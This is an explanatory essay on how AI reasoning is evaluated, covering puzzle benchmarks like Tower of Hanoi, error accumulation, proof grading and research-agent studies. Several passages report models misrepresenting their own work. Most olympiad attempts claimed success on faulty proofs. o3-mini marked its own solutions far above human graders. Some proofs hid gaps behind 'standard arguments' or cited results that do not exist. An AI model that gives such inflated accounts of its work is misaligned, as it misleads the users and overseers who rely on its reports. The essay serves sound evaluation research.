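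Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models. The researchers, who worked at Apple, chose puzzles partly because they suspected that models had already seen the problems in mathematics tests such as AIME. Their paper set off a public argument, and in November 2025 they revised it to answer their critics. The other puzzles were:

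- Checker Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers change sides along a row with one empty space. A checker can slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution has (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which *n* actors and their *n* agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

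The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. The tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator then carried out the moves. An attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move, but the solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

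Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and scored close to zero with eight or more.

Two further findings seemed to rule out ordinary explanations for the failures. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first used more reasoning tokens, but near the size where their scores collapsed they began to use fewer, although most had plenty left. The models also failed at about the same sizes when the prompts for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping included a solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

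### How small slips add up

If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes $t$ moves with probability $p^t$. For Tower of Hanoi this gives:

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 7 disks (127) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 28% | 8% | Under 0.01% | 0% |
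| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

Each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. With 99% accuracy per move, the score falls from 73% at five disks to 53%, 28%, 8% and 0.6% at nine. The system's method and its accuracy per move are the same throughout, even though the scores look like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) therefore objects that Apple's results need to be compared with a baseline of this kind.

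The argument is older than Apple's paper. Dziri and colleagues had used it in *Faith and Fate* (2023), on the limits of transformers (the type of network behind language models) in tasks made up of many steps. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, used it the same year in a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". For them it showed a basic limit, but the formula also works in the other direction. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps that a model can complete with probability $s$:

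$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of $H$ = 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, $H$ is 693, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. Each tenfold increase in length takes an improvement of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step, which would hardly show on a test of single steps.

A constant error rate per move does not quite fit Apple's results, however. If "nearly perfect" at five disks means 24 successes in 25 attempts, Claude's accuracy was about 99.87% per move, and at that rate it should have solved about 71% of the eight-disk puzzles. Even if 24 out of 25 was lucky and its true success rate at five disks was 80%, it should have solved about 16% of them. Its actual score was close to zero, so its moves must have become less reliable in the larger puzzle.

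Shojaee and colleagues reply differently to the idea that long answers simply give more room for error. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of words, and it still collapsed, slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. But errors don't have to come from random sampling. A pupil who always gets 7 × 8 wrong is more likely to fail a longer calculation, because it is more likely to include 7 × 8.

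### Running out of room

The first well-known criticism was that the models didn't have enough tokens to write out their answers. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, estimates that each move takes ten tokens. At that rate, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the 64,000-token limit, but a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 and does not.

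Most of the models failed with fewer than nine disks. Even at nine, the list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens, so the token limit can't explain these failures. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained them, but it wrongly assumed that the models wrote out the whole list again after every move. It also said it used five tokens per move when its formula used ten. The revised comment corrects both mistakes. Khan and colleagues place the limit at 13 disks and say that this matches the failures Apple reported, but those failures began five or six disks earlier.

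Lawsen now argues that the models chose to stop early. In one example from someone else's re-run, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That choice could also explain why the models produced less reasoning on the largest puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the mistakes come far too early for Lawsen's explanation. With ten disks, the first illegal move typically falls within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. With eight, it falls around move 40 or 50 of 255 (the paper gives both numbers). A model that only stops early leaves a list that is correct as far as it goes, so stopping early is unlikely to be the main cause. But a model that judges the job too long may also write moves without working them out. Counting how many failed lists were only incomplete and how many contained an illegal move would show how much of the collapse Lawsen's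 explanation accounts for.

### Crossings that nobody can make

Lawsen's second criticism was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, and the first version of Apple's paper counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. Lawsen says the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model recognising this.

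The revised paper leaves out these sizes. It argues that its main finding still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve. The first illegal crossing came as early as the fourth. The paper suggests that the models had seldom seen larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web contains few worked examples. If so, familiarity may also partly explain the models' success on Tower of Hanoi.

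*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases and giving it ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, the case in which the models in Apple's study had begun to fail. It also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

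The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. One pair can stay in the boat and take another pair across on each trip, which makes 99 crossings over and 98 back, or 197 in all, following the same pattern throughout. With five pairs and three seats, no routine this simple works, and most sequences of crossings break a rule or fail to reach a solution. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles, or even versions of the same puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues say something similar, and mostly compare sizes within each puzzle. But even within River Crossing, adding pairs makes the task longer without always making it harder.

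Lawsen also pointed out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, while the simulator accepted any legal solution. A model that followed the instruction would have been solving a much harder problem than the one Apple graded. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the minimum.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

The algorithm was included in the prompt so that the models would not have to find a method themselves. For Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm was the three-step method above, written as a short program. The puzzle is a standard textbook exercise, so the models very probably knew the method already, and being reminded of it would make little difference. The result suggests that their difficulty was in carrying out the method.

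Shojaee and colleagues answer that Checker Jumping is less familiar and that the algorithm didn't help there either. But their Checker Jumping algorithm is just to try every legal move in turn and back up when a line of play fails, so the model still has to find out which moves lead to the solution. A better test would supply a rule that determines each move from the current board. If the models still failed at the same puzzle size, the problem would clearly lie in following instructions.

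Lawsen tested knowledge of the method directly by asking four models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen's comment reports that they did very well, but it gives no scores, and Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a proper sample. A correct program shows that a model can produce the method, though perhaps only from memory. It doesn't show that the model can carry out the 32,767 moves itself.

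Some critics objected more broadly that failing to write out a very long list is weak evidence about reasoning in general. Hardly anyone could write down 1,023 moves without a mistake, yet nobody concludes that people can't reason. A sensible person would refuse or write a program. Shojaee and colleagues compare their ban on programs to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the students understand.

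The comparison justifies the ban but not the length of the task. An examiner who wanted to know whether students understood integration would set a few varied problems, and wouldn't fail a student for one slip in the thousandth line. This objection is convincing against the claim that a model can't reason. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that these models could not reliably carry out a known procedure for a few hundred steps unaided. The experiment measured that limitation, which matters to anyone who wants a model to carry out such procedures.

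### Solving it in stages

If models fail long puzzles because the answer is too long, they should do better when asked for a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this on Tower of Hanoi with three to ten disks. Each request gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves. The model still did badly from about eight disks, and it wrote less per request on the largest puzzles. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks and often repeating legal moves back and forth indefinitely.

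These results count against the idea that the models failed because they ran out of space to write their answers. The failures could still come from errors that accumulated over many moves, because a model has to make the same total number of correct moves whether it writes them in one answer or in fifty.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed that explanation too, at least for illegal moves. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, without their reasoning modes, make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. A model therefore could not lose track of the disks or ruin the attempt with a single bad move. Both models still failed, and with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They tended to loop through the same positions. With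 eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated its previous move there about 40% of the time.

A solver with a reliable procedure would not keep returning to earlier positions, so this behaviour is better evidence of a missing procedure than Apple's scores are. But the study covers only two models, with one run of each condition, and does not show what the models lacked. Continuing a familiar list of moves is different from working out the next move from a position in the middle of the puzzle. The moves follow a regular pattern, with the smallest disk moving every second time, so a model may be able to extend the list without knowing why it works. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the whole solution at once may have been easier because the models could draw on memorised solutions. Asking the models for complete solutions from unusual starting positions would test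 this.

Khan and colleagues let models write and run Python programs instead. They gave o4-mini and GPT-4o a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. GPT-4o carried out a faulty plan and submitted the result. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan, saw it fail and switched to one that worked. Without tools, o4-mini had sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. These are single logged conversations, so they show what o4-mini could do but not how often. Adding tools also changes the claim under test, as it did for the letter-string analogies. o4-mini's check of its own plan is the more interesting result, because merely running a program involves no such check.

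### Telling slips from a missing procedure

Three measurements separate accumulating slips from a missing procedure much better than the final score does.

One measure is accuracy per step. The tester marks each step by whether it follows correctly from the position the model was in, even if an earlier mistake led there. Otherwise a single slip makes every later step look wrong. If this accuracy stays the same throughout the task, the formula $p^t$ predicts the final score. If it drops as the task goes on, something else is going wrong.

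The position of the first error can also help show whether a system has the full procedure. A system that slips at a constant rate will typically make its first error at about the same step however long the task is. At 99% accuracy per step, half of attempts will contain an error within the first 69 steps, whether the solution takes 255 moves or 4,095. A system that lacks part of the procedure should instead fail where the task requires that part.

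Tower of Hanoi suits this test because each long solution contains the shorter ones. Before the solver can move the eleventh disk for the first time, the top ten have to be on another peg. In the standard solution for 12 disks, the first 1,023 moves are therefore the complete solution for ten. Yet Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues rightly call this inconsistent, but it is modest evidence. If the model slips at a constant rate per move, the position of the first error varies so much that an average of 100 over 25 attempts has a standard error of about 20. The gap between 50 and 100 is a little more than twice its standard error, and it was picked out from several comparisons.

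The same property makes it possible to test for recall. A model that had memorised only the five-disk solution could use it to begin any longer puzzle, swapping two pegs where necessary. The memorised moves would run out after move 31, when the sixth disk has to move for the first time. Memorised solutions for six and seven disks would run out after 63 and 127 moves. A cluster of first errors just after one of these points would suggest recall rather than slips, which would be spread evenly. Apple plots where the first errors occurred but combines all puzzle sizes in one graph, which would obscure any such cluster.

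Finally, the tester can correct the mistake and measure how well the model continues. A model that merely slipped should continue as accurately as before, while one that lacks the procedure should soon go wrong again, probably at the same kind of step. If the model does better after the correction than with the mistake left in, the mistake was causing further errors.

### Keeping a running total

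Sinha and colleagues made this last measurement on a task so simple that finding a method can't be the difficulty. They gave each model a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of various sizes, and nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time.

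Without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct for 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had an 86% chance. Its accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, even though each turn was marked against the model's own previous total.

The decline had two likely causes. The model may handle long texts less well, or its earlier mistakes may lead it to make more. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length accounted for some of the decline. But accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A system trained to continue text will tend to continue a text full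 of mistakes with more mistakes.

Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too did worse when the history contained errors. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did no worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In their written reasoning, they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because of the training, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns.

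Self-conditioning can therefore lower a model's score on a long task, separately from independent slips or a missing procedure. The ordinary models could do every step, and did them much better once the earlier errors were removed from the record. Self-conditioning may also explain some of the looping that Su and colleagues saw, since their models weren't reasoning models and had their full history of moves in context. It explains Apple's results for reasoning models less convincingly. Those models wrote the whole list in one answer, where earlier errors also remain in context, but Sinha and colleagues tested the effect only across turns.

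They also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. The results for reasoning models were:

| Model | Longest list | Accuracy per step if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
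| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.8% |

The last column comes from solving $p^t = 0.8$. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these four models, but GPT-5 could complete about 18 times as many steps as Gemini with an 80% chance of success. If GPT-5 made each move in Tower of Hanoi as reliably as it did each step of this sum, it would solve ten disks about 90% of the time. That is a big assumption, because the order of the words doesn't matter in a sum and a model can add them in groups, while each move in Tower of Hanoi depends on the one before.

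Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long, simple tasks are failures of execution and shouldn't count as an inability to reason. Their experiment shows that execution errors alone can cause such failures, but not that they caused the failures on Apple's puzzles. River Crossing in particular also requires finding a plan.

### Nine puzzles in 2026

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended Apple's design to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that make a set of logical conditions hold). They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at five or more levels of difficulty per puzzle, and used a program to check every solution.

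GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests overall and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. Both went well beyond the levels where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple originally tested, broke down. Averaged over all models and puzzles, the steepest drop came between the third and fourth levels. Before running the tests, the researchers had argued that performance should decline gradually if a model uses algorithmic reasoning and collapse abruptly if it uses pattern matching. They conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics.

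The abruptness of the collapse doesn't support this conclusion. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, its chance of completing a solution of length $L$ is $p^L$. The paper gives this formula and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi. A solver that follows the correct algorithm with occasional slips would therefore fail the paper's test for algorithmic reasoning. Plotting scores against the number of moves instead of the level would help, because the decline expected from slips then has a known shape. The paper's other evidence is more useful: models stated the rules correctly and then broke them, and longer reasoning still ended in invalid solutions.

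The models' strengths were also very uneven. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third level on. But it failed at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. GPT-5 Pro probably knew the method, which fits into three lines. The study describes the failures at that level as "collapse", its term for answers that are incomplete or that the checking program can't read, so GPT-5 Pro may have stopped writing instead of making a wrong move. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and these scores are weak evidence of how far their successors would get.

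## Judging proofs, research and other work without an answer key

In the puzzle experiments, a program could check every move, but most of the work people want from a language model can't be checked this way. Somebody has to read a proof, a research paper or a business plan and decide whether it is any good.

Readers can rarely check every claim, so they also rely on signs that tend to accompany good work, such as fluent prose, orderly structure, correct terminology and a confident tone. These signs are fairly reliable in human writing, because people who can write like specialists have usually learned the subject. They are much less reliable in text from a language model, especially when the text appears to show more knowledge of the subject than the reader has.

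### Copying the manner of a better model

In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

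On tests with definite answers, however, Gudibande and colleagues found that training an imitation model on more of ChatGPT's conversations left its scores flat or lowered them. They used a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, a set of factual questions and a programming test. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained how one machine-learning method improves on another. Each answer had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's list was mostly correct and the imitation's was completely wrong.

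The researchers excluded coding questions from the comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. The workers would have had the same difficulty with many of the remaining factual claims. Judgments from GPT-4, the second judge, showed the same trends.

The flat scores may slightly overstate the failure. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that some of the declines could have come from training the models on chatty answers when some tests expect short ones. They also trained a model on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of one test, and the model's score on that test rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. Training on a stronger model's output can therefore pass on more than style if the examples cover the task.

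Developers have since had much more success training models to imitate worked solutions. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of which were correct solutions written out step by step by its large model R1. The 7-billion-parameter version solved more than half of the problems in the 2024 AIME. We therefore can't tell whether a model can do a task just from knowing that it learned from another model's output.

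### Marking the whole proof

AIME marks only the final number, so a model can get full marks with a faulty argument. The USA Mathematical Olympiad, which pupils qualify for partly through AIME, requires full proofs. Soon after the 2025 competition, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had eleven reasoning models attempt each of its six problems four times. Two of four experienced competitors independently marked each solution out of 7, using a scheme agreed in advance.

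The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. One of the 168 solutions from those seven earned full marks. In many of the proofs, the models called a crucial step trivial or assumed that a pattern seen in small cases always held.

People who fail such a problem generally know it, but the models almost always claimed success, except in two attempts where OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. The models' stated confidence was therefore almost useless for telling which proofs were sound.

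Petrov and colleagues also gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and a sample marking, and had them mark the solutions. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, whereas the human judges gave them 0.9. It ranked QwQ first, although the human judges had ranked that model joint ninth, and it ranked their top choice ninth. The newer o4-mini came much closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

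These scores are far out of date. An OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. In 2026, a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models entered officially and scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). Claude Fable 5 completed the whole 2026 contest, according to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), but the grading was unofficial. A different frontier model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. A complete proof earned 7 points, and a proof that left an essential step unproved earned none, however polished it was.

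Model graders have improved too, but they still make serious mistakes. In the Nemotron entry, both automatic evaluations credited proofs of Problems 3 and 6 that received only one point from the official graders. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between an automatic grader and human ones, but warns that the grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. A high correlation also doesn't rule out inflated marks, because a grader that gave every proof two points more than the human graders did would still correlate perfectly with them.

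### Proofs that a program can check

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use a program instead of graders to check every step of a proof. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, asks models to write, check and repair proofs in a small logical notation that fits into a short prompt. The program overlooks minor slips of notation, so a misplaced symbol doesn't count as bad reasoning, and reports the first real error.

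The ProofGrid paper argues that right answers can hide weak reasoning. It contrasts o4-mini's reported 99.5% on the 2025 AIME with the model's 6% on one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, where o3 scored 22%. The comparison is less direct than it looks, because OpenAI obtained the 99.5% with a Python interpreter available and the two tests set different problems in different notations. Measuring how often right answers rest on unsound reasoning would require marking both the answer and the argument on the same problems.

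ProofGrid provides better evidence when it tests the same inference in two settings. Models often used a faulty step in a proof and then rejected that step when shown it by itself. As an invented example, a model might conclude that it rained from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", yet call this inference invalid when asked about it separately. Such a model can recognize the error but doesn't reliably avoid it while writing a proof. This suggests that any long argument can be tested easily by asking the model about each important step in a new conversation.

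### Questions solved but never published

Olympiad problems are new each year, but they resemble thousands of older ones. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had proved each result in about five pages or less and had never put the answers online. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

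The organisers did not mark this first round, so the verdicts came from informal discussion. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes trying all ten problems with an unreleased model. OpenAI first thought its proof of the second problem was probably right, but withdrew that judgement after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still considered five of the proofs likely to be correct. Its staff had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The result is evidence of what the model could do with skilled supervision, but doesn't show how often it would succeed alone.

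A wrong proof can be hard to recognise even when the answer is available. Google DeepMind's Aletheia produced two solutions to the seventh question, one valid and one invalid. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), the invalid solution contained a well-hidden fatal error, and GPT-5.4 had difficulty formulating a precise objection to it.

For the second round, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four publicly available systems themselves on ten new problems, with no human help during the run (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Thirty specialists marked the 39 solutions, which were labelled with randomly assigned animal names, and at least two refereed each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees who were unsure whether a gap was minor had to ask whether they would trust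 a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction. A correct solution could not fail because of bad writing or missing citations.

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. One proof, in the theory of random processes, took a different route from the human solution and impressed the referees. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. The organisers had dropped one candidate problem because an AI system immediately reduced it to a published result, and in preliminary tests other models had failed on all ten problems they kept. The pass rate would therefore probably be higher on more routine questions.

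The referees often found proofs that worked out the routine parts in great detail but skipped the hardest step by appealing to "standard arguments". One solution relied on two results attributed to published papers, but neither result seems to appear in them, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one. These proofs were written like mathematical papers but lacked an argument where it mattered most. The same systems also produced correct proofs, so readers could tell little from the form about whether a proof was correct.

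Another problem shows how imitation and ability can overlap. Richard Schwartz had recently solved a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands, and he asked for a similar result about a different class of shapes. He designed the question so that nobody could apply his published theorem directly. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and some solutions followed his text line by line, down to the labels, without proper credit. Adapting the proof correctly takes mathematical skill, but Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew his proof could do it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The success is therefore good evidence that these systems can adapt a proof, but weak evidence that they could have found the original idea.

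The largest gain in quality was expensive. The academic system *ProofCouncil* (2026), which relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, solved six problems at about $350 each in model costs. GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four of the nine problems where the two can be compared, at about $12 each. With so few problems, a lead of two could easily be luck.

### Giving agents a research question

A First Proof problem is already well defined, whereas a researcher also has to decide what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on this kind of work using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. The agent, running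 Claude Opus 4.8, received only the research question, six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate funds for computing. An original author of each paper then reviewed the agent's version.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both rejections. In the second study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

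The agents' initial ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but they gave up the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. In the personas study, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its reviewing tool kept rejecting the drafts and identified many of the weaknesses that the human reviewer later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failures.

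Both reviewers complained that the papers were hard to read, even after the researchers had asked the agents to rewrite them more clearly, so polished writing did not mislead them. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents did real experimental work but were weak at judging its value.

Two papers are a very small sample, although a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they were co-authors of the evaluation who had already answered the questions in their own way. But their criticisms were specific, so prejudice alone is unlikely to explain the low marks. The study also has no human comparison. The original authors had spent months on the work, while the AI had six days. Scores from other researchers given the same questions and deadline would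 show how much of the failure came from the time limit.

### Ways of checking, and what they cost

Blind grading by experts with a fixed rubric is the most widely useful check. Hiding the author's identity prevents prejudice, and writing the rubric beforehand stops graders from rewarding whatever the work does well. The marking guide in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives 7 points for a complete proof, 6 for one with small gaps, and 1 for substantial partial progress, so a sketchy argument can't earn 6 even if it reads well.

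The main drawback of expert grading is the time it takes. First Proof's referees met for two days and together spent about 60 working days on 39 short solutions, or about a day and a half per solution. Ordinary peer review takes less time but is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

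Planted errors test the grader. The tester takes proofs known to be correct, inserts one false step into some of them, and mixes these with the untouched ones. Suppose a grader catches 70% of the planted errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound proofs. If 40 of 100 new proofs are flawed and the grader does equally well on them, it will pass 12 flawed proofs and 54 sound ones. The share of passed proofs that are flawed is then

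$$\frac{12}{12+54} \approx 18\%.$$

Planting errors in proofs takes little work once the correct proofs exist, but it tends to overstate how good the grader is. A planted sign error may be easier to spot than a mistake the model makes on its own, which was plausible enough for the model to produce. A test built from real errors that specialists have already identified is harder and more realistic.

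A tester can question the system about its own choices, as in an oral exam. They might ask for a full proof of the step described as standard, or ask what would go wrong without one of the assumptions. For the personas paper, whose reviewer thought the main traits looked hand-picked, the obvious question is why the agent chose those five. This requires little beyond the time of someone who can judge the replies. But a model can invent a good reason afterwards, and even its original chain of thought may not reflect the real process. As a control, the tester can present a choice the system did not make and ask for its reasons. If the system's defense is just as fluent, its explanations are poor evidence of understanding.

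Independent replication is the main check on experiments. Rerunning the original code takes little effort, but it only shows that the code produces the reported numbers. Kirgis's agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and the reviewers still rejected the papers because the experiments did not support the conclusions. A replication that uses new data or a fairer comparison can find such faults. In the personas study, the agent's main claim no longer held when it gave a rival method the same training budget. Such replications can take as much computing time as the original experiments, which here used hundreds of hours on specialised processors.

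### What a Lean proof certifies

In a machine-checked proof, the author writes the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program, rather than a reader, checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. A confident tone doesn't affect the check, and the program rejects an appeal to "standard arguments" unless someone has supplied them in full.

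The program can't tell whether the formal statement says what the author meant. The twin prime conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A correct formal version and a faulty one can look almost the same:

- Correct: for every number *N* there is a number *p* such that *p* is greater than *N*, and *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.
- Faulty: for every number *N* there is a number *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *N*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.

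The faulty version is trivial to prove with *p* = 0, which is never greater than *N*, so the "if" condition never applies. Lean would accept this proof, which is valid but has nothing to do with twin primes.

Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and every new definition it uses, and check that the proof adds no axioms of its own. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but it is harder in new areas of mathematics, where the definitions may be the most difficult part. Translating the proof into Lean also takes effort, though models now do much of that work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify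 it.

Lean can't establish that a result is new either. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, in The Decoder, reports that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Valid formal proofs of all ten would not have exposed the mistake.

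A valid proof also doesn't have to be understandable. When the AI system Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 in Lean, apparently with no earlier solution in the literature, a mathematician had to write a separate explanation. That explanation, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), notes that the formal proof raises confidence in the result but may be hard to understand.

### The 722 manuscripts

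On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, including claimed major advances on long-standing problems. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have only the written arguments, some of which OpenAI acknowledges may contain errors.

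Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to correct proofs, statements and assumptions. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company said an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the serious error. A complete Lean proof would catch a sign error that breaks an argument.

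Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because specialists had barely begun to read the papers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The quality of the writing varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. A mathematician reports in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

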